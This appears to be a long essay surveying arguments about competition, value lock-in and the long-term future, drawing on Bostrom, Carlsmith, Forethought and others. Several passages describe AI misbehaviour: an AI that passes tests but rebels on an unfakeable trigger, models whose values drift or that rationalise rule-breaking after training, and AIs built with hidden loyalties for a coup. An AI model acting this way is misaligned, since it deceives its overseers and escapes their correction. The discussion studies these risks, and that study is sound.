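Assadi thinks people could avoid an evolutionary future only through a world government, strong coordination between separate powers, or a strong advantage of defence over attack.

A world government could ban practices that nearly everyone dislikes but that give their users an advantage. Assadi defines a world government as a body with a monopoly on legitimate force over the whole of civilisation, including any settlements in space. As evidence that one could form, he points to a long trend towards larger units. Single cells came before animals, and animals before ant colonies and wolf packs. Human bands gave way to cities, then to empires, then to a world economy that a few superpowers dominate. But no state has ever ruled the whole world, and even a world government that lasted a million years would exist for less than a thousandth of the time that plants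 may have left on Earth.

National governments might voluntarily form a world government. National elites already copy each other's policies, for example on human cloning, but international bodies cannot use force. The International Atomic Energy Agency can withhold help with nuclear power from a country that it thinks is building a bomb, but it can do little else. A new religion or ideology might unite countries even if diplomacy fails. Someone in the year 600 guessing which state might come to rule the Middle East and North Africa would have thought of Persia and Byzantium and missed the rise of Islam.

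A world government could also come from conquest. Britain's share of world output rose from about 1% to 15% with the industrial revolution, and Assadi suggests that a similar acceleration might take a country from 15% to 95%. That seems too high, because the ratio of Britain's output to the rest of the world's rose about 17-fold, and the same increase would take a country from 15% to about 76%. Even a much larger share might not be enough for conquest, because a poor country with nuclear weapons, such as North Korea, can deter far richer enemies. A reliable missile shield could remove that protection.

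Separate powers might instead agree to limit competition. In the 1970s, fishers in Alanya, Turkey, limited the number of licences, divided the sea into numbered spots and drew lots for them. Each fisher moved along one spot a day, and they policed the system themselves. Governments have also agreed to limit the chemicals that damage the ozone layer. These are fairly easy cases, though, because fishers can see anyone in the wrong spot, and industry found substitutes for the chemicals.

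Rivals can fail to agree even when an agreement would benefit both. They may not know each other's strength, and revealing it may be dangerous. The United States cannot easily prove that its nuclear weapons would survive a surprise attack without helping an enemy find them. Rivals may also be unable to guarantee that they will keep an agreement. If two countries agree that one of them has a 60% chance of winning a war, that country could take 60% of the disputed land without fighting. But the land would make it stronger, and nothing would stop it from demanding more the next year.

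Technology might help with both problems. Cryptography could let a state prove one fact while hiding others, and rivals could deposit money as security or build robots together to enforce a treaty. AGIs might show each other their code. But such systems could be easy to subvert. In 2015, the organisers of a programming contest asked for software that seemed to check nuclear warheads honestly but secretly accepted fakes, and the winning program accepted an object with very little nuclear material in it. An AI built like today's systems might also find its own code about as hard to interpret as we find our brains.

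Agreement would be easier if people came to want the same things. Some moral disputes may be disputes about facts, which more research could settle. People also tend to gain less from each extra dollar as they get richer, so they have less reason to risk a war for more. Assadi notes that this declining benefit reflects present human psychology, which may change.

If defence were much easier than attack, groups could ignore their competitors, but nobody yet knows which of the two advanced weapons will favour. The sea protected foragers on the Andaman Islands in the Indian Ocean long after farmers had taken over most good land on the continents, though this protection weakened once outsiders had better ships. Distance might similarly protect groups in space, and in tens of billions of years the expansion of the universe will separate groups of galaxies completely. A group with unusual values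 could compete as hard as everyone else until it was safe and then live as it liked, but its members would have to give up a lot for the sake of a very distant future.

### A lower bound on the probability

Assadi uses the three conditions to set a minimum probability:

P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defensive advantage, given neither of the others)

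Someone who puts each of these probabilities at 60% gets 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.216, or about 22%. This is a minimum because the conditions let humanity choose its future but do not guarantee that it will. For example, a world government might do nothing to restrain competition. The formula also assumes that humanity neither dies out nor loses control to AI first. If there is a 20% chance of one or the other, the figure falls to about 17%.

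Assadi thinks that to be very confident humanity will choose its future, people must be very confident that at least one of the conditions will hold, though not any particular one. Someone who is 80% sure of each condition, even if the others fail, should put the chance of all three failing at 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, which is less than 1%. The conditions are also related. If no world government ever forms, that might be because conquest is too difficult, which would make a strong defensive advantage more likely.

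The formula treats competition as decisive whenever all three conditions are absent. If it were decisive in only half of those cases, the 22% would fall to 11%.

The present offers a partial test, because all three conditions seem to be absent and competition does not decide everything. Many countries restrict nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels, although it is generally safer and could make their economies more competitive. Religions and constitutions have also kept features that give nobody an obvious advantage. Assadi replies that this freedom may be temporary. People now live far above subsistence, so they can keep habits that make them less competitive. They could become poor again if growth stopped and population kept rising, but future birth rates are uncertain. He also argues that technology now changes too fast for selection to work, because the best way to run an industrial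 society may be out of date before it can spread everywhere.

Small disadvantages could matter a great deal over very long periods. If two groups start out equal and one's annual growth rate is 0.01 percentage points higher, the slower group would still have about 48% of the total after 1,000 years and 27% after 10,000. After 100,000 years it would have less than one part in 20,000. Two centuries of survival is therefore weak evidence that a custom can last if it slows a group's growth.

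But this calculation assumes that one group keeps the same advantage for 100,000 years. Carlsmith (2025), in *Video and transcript of talk on can goodness compete*, points out that there may be no single best competitor. A shark, for example, would beat a gorilla in water but lose on land. If the winning strategy keeps changing, a custom that puts a group at a disadvantage may never face the same pressure long enough to disappear.

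So the assumption that competition is always decisive looks too strong. Even where it is decisive, it might lead to a future that people would have chosen anyway, which would not be evolutionary by Assadi's definition. His minimum therefore also depends on what competition would select.

### If only useful things survive

Nick Bostrom's *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004) describes two bleak possibilities. In the first, people have moved their minds onto computers and find it cheaper to buy standard software for more and more mental tasks than to use their own abilities. The most successful minds become collections of bought software, and perhaps none of these minds is conscious. The economy could then be richer and more advanced than ours with nobody to enjoy it. In the second, minds stay conscious but do nothing except dull work, because anyone who spends time on jokes, music or friends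 falls behind.

Bostrom considers the hopeful reply that humour and art could survive competition because people evolved to enjoy them under it. They may have helped our ancestors show off abilities that were hard to fake. But if future minds had an easier way to prove their abilities, such as an independent test, selection might no longer favour humour or art.

In Assadi's example, space settlers who spent some of a star's energy on anything besides making more settlers might slowly lose out to those who spent it all on expansion. Eventually most of the universe might belong to agents whose main goal was to copy themselves.

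Scott Alexander's essay *Meditations on Moloch* (2014) applies this worry to competition in general. He uses Moloch, a god associated with child sacrifice, to represent any contest in which people give up something they value to keep up with others who have done the same. In one of his examples, a thousand fish farms share a lake. Each would earn $1,000 a month in clean water, but each farm's waste costs every farm $1 a month, so none of them earns anything. If every farm ran a $300-a-month filter, each would earn $700. But an owner who switches off the filter saves $300 and loses only $1, so the others soon have a reason to do the same.

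Alexander lists four things that limit such contests: spare resources, physical limits, the need to please customers, and coordination. Physical limits, for example, stop employers from demanding a 24-hour working day, because people have to sleep. Digital minds might not need sleep, and if they could copy themselves easily, they would soon use up any spare resources. Another of his essays, *Growing Children For Bostrom’s Disneyland* (Slate Star Codex Abridged, 2014), discusses a later scenario of Bostrom's in which billions or trillions of agents, probably digital, are stuck in brutal competition of this kind.

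Alexander may exaggerate how selfish people are. Nintil's *Slaying Alexander's Moloch* argues that niceness can win if people are, say, 95% selfish instead of 100%. Whether that would save the lake depends on how many farms share it. In Alexander's example, an owner who values a neighbour's dollar at five cents would value running the filter at about $51, far less than it costs. If the lake had 6,000 farms, the same owner would find the filter just worth running.

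A little kindness can change what people choose, but it does not protect kind people from selection. Owners who ran the filter would still earn $300 a month less than those who did not. If the most profitable farms bought up the others, selfish owners would end up owning the farms on the lake, even if most owners had been generous at the start.

### What competition has already produced

In *Transcript of Beren Millidge’s Keynote at The Post-AGI Workshop* (December 2025), the AI researcher Beren Millidge doubts that harsh competition destroys everything of value. Plankton compete fiercely in water that is much the same everywhere, yet no single species has replaced the rest. When one species becomes very common, others evolve to counter it, and its advantage shrinks.

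Millidge argues that human values came from competition too. Friends help each other survive, curiosity helps animals learn, and anger makes people punish cheats. Societies later built ideas such as honour and justice on these drives. He sees liberal toleration as a similar invention, because it lets people with different beliefs work together. He adds that liberal societies outcompeted most others in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries.

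This argument is a good reply to the view that competition can only destroy what we care about, but it is less reassuring about how the winners would treat everyone else. Victorian Britain, for example, tolerated many religions at home while ruling India without giving most Indians any say.

Millidge does not expect values like ours to appear everywhere. He lists several conditions for them, and some features of AI might remove those conditions.

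| Condition | How AI might change it |
|---|---|
| Roughly equal power | One AI may be much stronger than the others |
| Deals that benefit both sides | AIs with one fixed goal each may have little to trade |
| A risk of cheating, which makes honesty worth valuing | AIs may read each other's minds, so that nobody can cheat |
| Repeated dealings, and memory of past behaviour | AIs may live indefinitely and forget nothing, which should help |
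| Good communication | AIs may share thoughts directly, which should also help |
| Too little computing power to work out every case | AIs may calculate exactly when betrayal pays, and need no general rule against stealing |

Repeated dealings encourage honesty only if the victim can do something about a betrayal. Suppose two honest traders each gain 3 coins a month. A cheat gains 5 coins once, but then the victim becomes more careful and the cheat gains only 1 coin a month. Honesty pays better as long as the chance of trading again the next month is always above one-half. But if one trader is strong enough to take 5 coins every month, that trader gains more by cheating, however often they trade.

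An AI stronger than any other might still be weaker than all the others together, and they could unite to restrain it. Millidge expects coalition politics to be important in that situation. People would be safer if the coalition needed them or if enough of its members cared about them.

AIs might also merge instead of trading. Millidge thinks empires stopped growing largely because rulers had to rely on other people. A pharaoh had to send a general, who might then try to take the throne. An AI could send a copy of itself and stay in constant contact. Many minds might combine into one this way, though the speed of light would limit its size. A single thought would take minutes in a mind spread around a star, and years in one spread between stars.

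Millidge hopes that minds would join only if the combined mind had values they could share. A commenter on the talk objects that minds might instead accept a bargain weighted by power. For example, an AI that wanted staples and had 1% of the bargaining power could join a mind that wanted paperclips, and the combined mind would care 99% about paperclips and 1% about staples. If people had almost no bargaining power, they could expect the combined mind to give their values almost no weight.

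Other commenters accept that AIs might cooperate but doubt that this would preserve what people value. One compares such AIs to corporations, which have reputations and make agreements, and says a world of only corporations would be dead. Another distinguishes caring about a friend from being friendly for the benefits. This commenter learned as a child to ask parents for lifts and gave up the habit when it stopped being useful, and an AI could drop its allies just as easily. A third points to how people have treated other species, which suggests that kindness is common mainly between those of similar power.

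In a reply, Millidge mostly agrees. He says that competition can produce good things but does not always do so, and that cooperation among AIs need not include humans.

AIs that could read each other's minds would avoid partners who planned to betray them as soon as they would benefit from it. Competition might therefore favour sincerely loyal AIs, which partly answers the worry about false friends. But even loyal AIs would have no reason to be loyal to someone with nothing to offer. Of the main liberal institutions, property and contracts between AIs of similar strength therefore seem most likely to survive long competition, much more so than votes and rights for people whom nobody needs.

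### When good values are a handicap

Carlsmith separates two problems that he thinks Alexander's essay does not distinguish clearly enough. The first is like an arms race, in which each side would prefer that everyone had fewer weapons, so all of them would gain from an agreement. He is optimistic about many such problems because better technology may make agreements easier. He worries more about the second problem, that some good values may in themselves be a disadvantage in competition.

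Competition would often not eliminate good values. Someone who wants a universe full of happy people and someone who wants a universe full of paperclips both need energy, ships and weapons first. The good side can copy everything its rival does until the competition is over, and then make happy people instead of paperclips. Carlsmith calls this idea the strategy-stealing assumption, a name he takes from the AI researcher Paul Christiano.

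The assumption fails if winning requires something the good side will not do, such as lying or exploiting workers. The good side may also have fragile human bodies to protect, and may lose time asking whether it is doing the right thing. Carlsmith warns that liberal arrangements could have a similar handicap. They have done well for about a century, but people have tried only a few of the possible political systems, and a harsher one might compete better.

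His most extreme example is a "locust", an agent that wants only to grow and consume resources as fast as possible. Most agents that reached a new galaxy would want to use it for something, but a locust would burn all of it to reach the next one 1% faster. Nobody could persuade it to slow down for everyone's benefit, because it values the waste itself.

One commenter thinks locusts are a smaller danger, because there is perhaps an 80% chance that space favours defence. Whoever reached a galaxy first could then defend it with few resources against attackers from far away. The same advantage would also protect locusts if they arrived first. If locusts and other settlers set out together, even slightly faster locusts would reach every distant galaxy first. But at half the speed of light, a probe that is 1% faster saves only about 20,000 years on a journey of a million light years, so settlers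 with a longer head start than that would still arrive first.

A universe of locusts might still have some value. The locusts would need spaceships and great intelligence, and Carlsmith thinks any mind able to understand itself may be conscious. He is less hopeful that they would feel pleasure, and he doubts that cooperation among the strong would extend to the weak. He suggests that such a world might be like nature today, which people see as a mixture of good and bad.

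Carlsmith concludes that the best futures probably require someone to stop locusts from arising or becoming powerful, though he finds the necessary controls frightening. A ban on creating locusts would not be enough, because ordinary agents could gradually become more like them if those that came to value growth for its own sake did slightly better than the rest. The enforcers could change in the same way, so they would have to keep their own values steady for as long as the danger lasted.

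## Could a set of values be preserved for millions of years?

Human enforcers could not keep their values steady for a million years, because they would die and their successors would want somewhat different things. AGIs might manage it. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue in Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023) that AGI would let people build an institution that pursued almost any chosen aim for at least millions of years. The aim could be to keep making decisions democratically, ban a weapon, honour a religion or do whatever a particular group would have wanted. Enemies might still destroy an institution that would have kept its aims if left alone.

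### Storing values in minds

The argument assumes AGI but not superintelligence. Engineers might still need some time after the first AGI to make one that was stable enough.

Founders have always been able to write down their aims, but a text covers few of the cases that come up later. Nobody can ask the people who wrote the Bible what they think of embryo research. A stored mind could answer such questions. It might be a copy of a founder's brain, or an AGI that had questioned the founders at length about how they would handle unusual cases. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence*, MacAskill compares this to a Supreme Court that could question the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton.

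A stored mind would also not need a successor. The economist Bryan Caplan argues that succession was by far the biggest source of ideological change in the Soviet Union and communist China. Stalin's successor denounced him within three years of his death, and Mao's successors let in private business. But ageing may matter less for most regimes. Forethought cites an analysis by the researcher Anders Sandberg in which the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer if he did not age.

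The institution would then need AIs with the goal of carrying out the stored mind's judgments. Nobody yet knows how to give an advanced AI exactly the goals its makers intend, a difficulty researchers call the alignment problem. Forethought thinks founders could probably solve an easier version, in which the AIs would only need to be human-level, their values would not have to match the founders' perfectly, and they could be slow and expensive if the founders could ban better ones. A founder might prefer a slightly inaccurate copy of their values that never changed to a hundred generations of heirs whose values each changed a little more. If people could not solve even this version, Forethought expects misaligned AIs would end up in charge, so ordinary human politics would not continue either.

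### Error correction

Computers occasionally store a 0 where there should be a 1. Suppose three computers hold the same digit, and each has a 1% chance of getting it wrong during a year, independently of the others. A majority vote gives the wrong answer only if at least two of them are wrong:

3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003, or 0.03%

The copies also need regular repair. If a wrong digit stays wrong until someone fixes it, and nobody checks for a century, each copy has a 63% chance of being wrong and the majority has a 70% chance. If a technician resets all three copies to the majority answer every year, the chance of losing the digit within a century is about 3%.

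A vote among three copies would still fail after about 3,400 years on average, far short of a million. But each extra pair of copies makes failure roughly 25 to 30 times less likely.

| Copies, with yearly repair | Chance of losing one digit within a million years |
|---|---|
| 3 | Almost certain |
| 5 | Almost certain |
| 7 | 29% |
| 9 | 1.2% |
| 11 | 0.04% |

If a mind took up a million billion digits, 31 copies would keep the chance of even one uncorrected error in a million years at about 0.3%. Engineers also have more efficient methods than simple repetition, and they can correct errors in calculation as well as in storage.

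This depends on the errors being independent. If a fault in the repair program had a 1 in 100,000 chance each year of corrupting every copy at once, the record would almost certainly not last a million years, however many copies there were. Forethought proposes keeping copies in many places to guard against fires and earthquakes, but that would not protect against a fault that all the copies share.

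### The same words with a new meaning

People can change what a text means without changing its words. The US Constitution has banned "cruel and unusual punishments" since 1791. In 2005 the Supreme Court decided that these words forbid executing anyone for a crime committed before the age of 18. American courts had allowed such executions for more than two centuries.

A stored mind reduces this problem but does not remove it. Suppose founders store a judge to protect democracy, and fifty thousand years later someone asks whether a person with a million copies should have a million votes. The judge would have to learn a lot about the new world before answering, and what it learns, or the order in which it learns it, could change its view of what democracy requires.

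Forethought suggests several checks. The institution could start many fresh copies of the judge, give each a different summary of the case and let them discuss it. It would suspect that values had drifted if the answer depended on the order of the evidence, or if a less informed copy heard a fair summary of the others' reasoning and was sure they had broken a rule it never wanted broken. For everyday work, the institution could often reset its AIs to a state it had already tested. It could not keep resetting an AI researcher that had to study one problem for years, so copies that had spent less time on the problem would have to approve each new idea.

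These tests could miss an AI that behaves well in every simulation but plans to rebel when it sees something the testers cannot fake, such as the factors of a number too large for them to factorise. Reading the AI's internal calculations might reveal the plan, but Forethought is unsure how readable future AIs will be. Votes among copies of a mind, like votes among computers, remove random drift but not shared errors. Copies of one mind probably share its blind spots, so an argument that misled one might mislead most of them.

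As a last resort, the institution could refuse to consider troublesome arguments. It could ban some kinds of philosophy, or stop technological and social change altogether so that few new cases came up. Forethought is especially confident that stability could last millions of years on Earth, because a completely stagnant society could achieve it. It also considers the argument about storing information solid. It is less sure that AIs would keep pursuing the right goals, because it cannot show that it has found every possible source of drift. Leaving aside aliens, it thinks it more likely than not that a society could stay stable for a trillion years.

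Forethought does not argue that anyone will build such an institution, and perhaps few people would want one they could not later change. It also allows that moral reflection might lead very different institutions to similar conclusions, in which case only those that refused to reflect could keep unusual values. Nor does it argue that stability would take much effort. If people stopped ageing, ran out of things to invent and could easily give AIs any aim, values might settle without anyone planning it.

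### Immortal firms and old software

Hanson doubts that immortality does much to keep values fixed. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, he points out that firms, clubs, cities and nations can last indefinitely, yet their values often change greatly. Software does not die either, but its values also change, and it gradually stops working well.

Firms change partly because the people in them change. A commenter on the post mentions founders leaving and trade secrets being lost. An institution staffed by copies of its founders would largely avoid these losses. Old software often fails because the machines and programs around it have changed. Someone who recreates the old machine can play a 1980 arcade game exactly as it was.

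This reply does not fully answer Hanson, though. The arcade game has stayed the same because nobody needs it to do anything new. A bank that had never changed its 1980 software could not offer online accounts. Similarly, an institution that had to deal with a changing world would have to let its AIs learn, and learning might change their values.

Hanson also doubts that AGIs will keep their values in a separate part of the mind that learning cannot affect. Forethought takes this worry seriously. Error correction could preserve an AI's values if they were in a separate file. But human values seem to be scattered across many habits, intuitions and ways of thinking, any of which experience can shift. Someone who becomes a landlord, for example, may start to see rent control differently without deciding to change their principles.

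### What further training does to AI values

Researchers can partly test this on today's AI. Developers first train language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, on vast amounts of text, then use chosen examples and rewards to teach them how to behave. Researchers can train the models further and see which values remain.

An early result about preserving values in AI was discouraging. *Language Models Resist Alignment* (2024) found that after further training, models tended to forget the values developers had added later and keep the patterns of their original training text. The effect was stronger in larger models.

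Later experiments show that a model's values depend heavily on the order and type of its training. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) asked models 550 questions on subjects such as immigration and abortion at many points during training. The models acquired most of their values early, from example conversations. When one small model learned from real chats with ChatGPT, its share of neutral answers on immigration rose by 38 percentage points and came close to its peak within the first tenth of that stage. Developers usually then teach a model which of two answers people prefer. This changed values much less, mainly because the two answers tended to express similar values, though one method still raised the share of supportive answers on climate change by 27 points.

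Values may therefore survive later training only because nothing in it opposes them. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested this by training models to give the answers that most Democrats or most Republicans gave in surveys, then trying to undo the result. Another round of training on example answers, split roughly evenly between the parties, restored balance from any starting point. Other methods left more of the old preference in place, and some could not restore balance in certain models with any mix of answers.

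An old preference could also persist underneath a new one. Some models had learned Republican answers first and Democratic answers later. When the researchers weakened the effect of the later training, these models switched back on 59% of the questions they had given a Democratic answer to. Models that had learned Republican answers both times did not switch. Preferences also spread to new models by accident. Small models trained only on a partisan model's answers to maths problems and other neutral tasks picked up some of its leanings.

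Even training on an unrelated subject can weaken a model's values. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) trained several models on 60,000 samples of chemistry teaching material. Attempts to trick the models into giving harmful answers worked about 2% of the time before this training and 20% to 60% of the time afterwards. Mixing in 3,000 of the original safety examples brought the rate back to about 2%. This resembles the yearly repair of stored digits, and it was possible only because someone had kept the original examples.

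Another case suggests that a model's values may be connected in ways nobody planned. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports that a well-behaved model trained on 6,000 examples of insecure computer code begins to praise dictators. The effect largely disappears when the training presents the same code as material for a security course. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, reproduced the effect but found that it depended heavily on superficial features of the examples, so it may be less general than it seemed.

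Some training seems to make an AI model's values harder to dislodge. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (2026), Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues rewarded a model at OpenAI for traits such as honesty and fairness, then trained it to give bad medical advice. Its scores on three broader tests of good behaviour fell by about 0.10 on average, compared with 0.36 for a model that had not first been rewarded for those traits. But the second model had received no reward-based training at all, so the traits may not explain the difference.

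Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, taught a model a set of written rules and then rewarded it for breaking them. It ended up breaking the rules nearly as often as a model that had never been taught them, but it had not forgotten them. When it broke the rules, its written reasoning nearly always included an argument that they did not apply, compared with only about a third of the time for the other model. A supervisor who checked only whether the model could still recite its rules would have missed the change.

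Researchers ran most of these experiments on small models, and often set out to change the models' values. An institution that wanted to keep its values would try to prevent such changes, and it could store the original model without further training. The results are therefore little evidence of whether a stored judge would last. They are more relevant to the AIs that would have to keep learning as they worked, which would probably need frequent repair.

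### Lock-in that nobody plans

Values could also become fixed by accident, because AI models learn from people and people learn from AI models. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) argues that this loop could lead a whole population to settle on false beliefs.

In their mathematical model, one AI and *N* − 1 people try to estimate an unknown number. Each person takes imperfect measurements, tells the AI what they now believe and hears the AI's combined estimate. They treat that estimate as independent evidence, although it partly repeats what they told the AI, so they count their own evidence twice. Let λ₁ be the weight the AI gives to each person's belief, and λ₂ the weight each person gives to the AI's. Each round trip multiplies the group's existing confidence by

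(*N* − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂

If this value is 1 or less, new measurements eventually lead everyone to the truth. If it is more than 1, confidence in existing beliefs grows faster than new evidence arrives, and the group becomes certain of a wrong number. With 100 people, weights just above 0.1 are enough to push the value above 1. A billion users would not necessarily do so, because people tend to give each member of a larger group less weight.

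Qiu and colleagues also simulated the process with 100 agents, all played by a small language model. The agents debated four questions from Reddit, such as whether population decline is good for young people. Another copy of the model played an expert whose only information was the agents' beliefs. After 200 rounds, opinion on each question had clustered near one extreme. This shows that the loop can push opinion toward an extreme, but unlike real people, the agents never received new evidence.

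The evidence from real users is mixed. Qiu and colleagues analysed about 740,000 ChatGPT conversations held on one website over a year, and measured the variety of ideas about morality, politics and religion in them. Variety fell over time among users of GPT-4 but rose among users of GPT-3.5. The trend also turned downwards at all three switches to a newer version for which there was enough data. Among the most active 1% of users, all six measures of variety pointed to a loss after new versions arrived, but only two results were statistically significant. The researchers do not know why variety fell and call the evidence preliminary.

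A narrower range of opinions over one year doesn't show that a belief could last a million years. People might notice that an AI was repeating their own views and start to trust it less. If that loss of trust reduced the product in the formula to less than 1, then in the model they would eventually find the truth.

### Mechanisms that could fix the future

In *Persistent Path-Dependence*, Forethought lists seven developments that could make events of this century matter for an extremely long time. Four would give people more control over the future: immortality, institutions run by AGI, the design of new minds, and the ability to edit one's own mind. The other three would remove sources of disruption: the end of major new inventions, the concentration of power in a few hands, and a lasting advantage of defence over attack.

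Some technologies could stop values from changing even without a dictator. The physicist Max Planck suggested that science advances largely because older scientists die and younger ones hold better views. MacAskill thinks moral progress may work similarly, so it could stop if people designed their successors to share their opinions. A religious believer might also edit their own mind so that no evidence could shake their faith.

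A government could try to secure a million years of control in stages. MacAskill describes one that makes its power safe for 10 years, uses that time to secure another 20, and then another 40. He calls the point at which this becomes self-sustaining "lock-in escape velocity". If the periods kept doubling, 17 successful steps would cover more than a million years. With a 90% chance of success at each step, the chance of completing all 17 would be only 17%, but with a 99% chance at each step, it would be 84%. The plan works well only if each period of control also makes the next step safer.

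Forethought has a more general reason to expect some kind of lock-in eventually. If a society has a fixed chance each year of entering a state it will never leave, it will almost certainly enter one given enough time. With a yearly chance of 1 in 10,000, it would have a 63% chance of entering one within 10,000 years and would almost certainly enter one within 100,000. This argument assumes that such permanent states exist, which Hanson doubts.

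MacAskill expects the variance in the future's value, a measure of how widely the possible outcomes are spread, to fall by about a third this century. Suppose the future will be worth either 0 or 100, and each is equally likely today. If the variance fell by a third, a well-informed observer could by 2100 give one of these outcomes a probability of about 79%. That is a big change, but it would leave a lot undecided. MacAskill attributes most of the fall to causes other than human extinction or an AI takeover. He does not calculate the figure from a model, and it depends heavily on his view that AGI will probably arrive this century.

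## Could one power, or one closed community, shut out change?

An institution that kept its values perfectly could still lose a war, face a revolt or find that its people preferred someone else's ideas. To last for millions of years, it would have to prevent all of these. One power might prevent them across the whole world, while a closed community might prevent them only among its own members as everyone else went on changing.

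### One decision-maker at the top

Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, defines a singleton as a world in which a single agency makes the decisions at the highest level. A singleton can stop any threat to its supremacy and control the main features of its territory, such as taxes and land allocation. It could be a dictatorship, a democratic world republic, or a superintelligent machine that enforced a few basic rules and otherwise stayed out of sight. It could also be a moral code rather than an organisation. If nearly everyone followed a code that required them to favour its other followers, and cheats were easy to spot, the code could coordinate the world much as a government would.

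A singleton could therefore contain as much variety as a liberal democracy does. Bostrom thinks one will probably form eventually, and that it could end arms races and other problems that separate powers may be unable to solve. But if a singleton adopted a ruinous economic system, its people could not emigrate, no rival could overtake it, and reformers could not point to somewhere better. All three are possible when a single country adopts such a system today.

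Forethought's argument in *AGI and Lock-in* depends on the narrower idea of a dominant institution. Such an institution has uncontested military and economic power, can produce as many reliably loyal AIs as it wants, and tries to stay in power for as long as possible. A world government of the kind Assadi describes might not qualify, because its soldiers could be human and might rebel. A dominant institution could still hold elections, because, as Forethought points out, a government can be impossible to overthrow and still let the public vote on what it does.

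### How regimes have ended

Forethought gives four common reasons governments have fallen: foreign intervention, the ageing and death of leaders, new technology that favours different values, and rebellion. Several of these often occur together. In 1989 the East German secret police employed about one in 180 people full-time, and had many more informers. But the country's leader was 77 and ill, West German television showed people how much better their neighbours lived, and the Soviet Union would not send troops to help. When about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig that October, the security forces did not shoot, and the Berlin Wall opened a month later.

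A power that ruled the whole world would have no foreigners to threaten it. Foreigners can end a regime by conquering it, as Spain and its local allies did to the Aztecs, but they can also change it just by arriving. Japan had almost given up guns during its long isolation, and took them up again after American warships came in 1853.

In an extract from his chapter *The Totalitarian Threat* (2008), posted on Econlib in 2005, Bryan Caplan argues that a totalitarian regime lasts only if its next leaders believe in it. While freer countries exist, the regime has to let its rising officials learn from them or fall behind, and what the officials see abroad weakens their faith. Caplan blames the Soviet collapse on this kind of softening. In a 2010 Econlib post, he says that Gorbachev's generation was not ruthless enough to keep power, and that Stalin would have saved the regime by killing a few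 million people.

Caplan puts the chance that Stalin would still be ruling Russia if he had achieved his hope of living forever at 80%, according to 80,000 Hours. Anders Sandberg disagrees. Stalin died in 1953, so Caplan's figure implies a yearly risk of losing power of only about 0.3%, far lower than most dictators have faced. Even at that risk, Stalin would have had only about a 3% chance of ruling for a thousand years, so ending ageing would not be enough to keep a dictator in power indefinitely. 80,000 Hours' *Stable totalitarianism* suggests that a dictator could instead leave an AI in charge of the army and the police, with orders to pursue the same goals after his death.

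New technology can also change which values prevail, as the printing press did when it helped Protestantism spread. Forethought thinks inventions mainly threaten rulers whose rivals are nearly as strong, because a small advantage can then decide who wins. A power that already controlled almost everything could adopt a useful invention itself or ban a dangerous one. Forethought is less sure that such a power could withstand cyberattacks, because a single attack might disable a centralised system everywhere at once, whereas in a divided world it might ruin only one country.

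AI could make rebellion harder by replacing soldiers who might refuse to shoot, and also by watching everyone all the time. Forethought estimates that renting enough chips to match a human brain's computing power cost about $10 an hour in 2022. At that price, one AI guard for each of the world's eight billion people would have cost about $700 trillion a year, roughly six times world output. But the price of computing has fallen between 6-fold and 300-fold per decade. At the fastest rate, the cost would fall to 2% of today's world output after ten years, while at the slowest it would still be about a sixth after twenty.

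A dominant institution could probably manage with much less surveillance. Forethought thinks it would mainly have to stop people from building weapons of mass destruction or a rival power, and from leaving for parts of space it did not control. It might not need to censor anyone, because people would be unable to threaten it whatever they believed.

### Who would agree to it?

Goldstein and Salib think it matters more how a dominant institution could arise than whether it would be stable. In Forethought's example, most of the world's economic and military powers agree to set one up. Goldstein and Salib see no reason why they would. Regular elections, separated powers and individual rights exist partly to assure every group that no other group will take over for good. Forethought suggests that groups with different values could strike a bargain and build AIs to enforce it. Goldstein and Salib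 answer that liberal societies already have contracts, laws and elections for making commitments, and that it is unclear why anyone would want a commitment that strong and long-lasting.

One reason leaders might shut out change is fear. If AI made wars and shifts in power many times faster, people might live through centuries' worth of upheaval in one lifetime. Forethought thinks leaders might then accept much stronger controls just to survive, and that once these controls existed, making them last far longer might take little extra effort. Leaders would not have to decide at the start to make the controls permanent.

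A few people might also seize power without anyone else's agreement. Forethought's 2025 work on AI-enabled coups describes three ways AI could help. A head of government could replace officials and soldiers with AIs that were openly loyal to him. A developer could secretly build loyalty to itself into AIs that the army later bought. Or a small group could keep the most capable AI to itself and use it to plan, hack and persuade far better than its opponents. Forethought suggests, among other precautions, training AIs to refuse to help with coups, letting outsiders check them for hidden loyalties, and giving several independent bodies access to the best systems.

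These precautions fit Goldstein and Salib's view that the separation of powers protects against lock-in. But separated powers work only while each can resist the others, and an army secretly loyal to one person would give that person control of the force that the others rely on. Goldstein and Salib therefore have a better answer to lock-in by agreement than to lock-in by force.

A successful coup would give its leaders control of only one country. If that country were a great power, the coup could have influence for a very long time, and 80,000 Hours thinks this may be the most likely way for totalitarianism to affect the distant future. But a regime with rivals would still face the problem Caplan describes, that officials learn from freer countries, unless AIs had replaced those officials.

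Caplan's main political worry is world government. He warns on Econlib (2008) that exaggerated fears of global disaster could lead people to create a world government, which a totalitarian movement could then take over. One reader of the 2005 post replies that a carefully planned world federation would be safer than an unplanned empire, partly because a would-be dictator could not use a foreign enemy as an excuse for emergency powers. Another reader doubts that written limits on such a government would hold if nobody could move abroad. Both points seem right, and it is hard to say which matters more.

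Caplan gives a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government will arise within the next thousand years and last at least another thousand. 80,000 Hours puts the chance of stable totalitarianism at less than 1% over roughly the next century. It assumes that a dictator with the necessary technology who tried to entrench his rule would have only a 5% chance of succeeding, partly because everyone else would resist. The two estimates may not be far apart, since a risk of 0.5% per century would add up to about 5% over a thousand years. Both are guesses, and 80,000 Hours says its own could be badly wrong.

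### Getting far enough ahead

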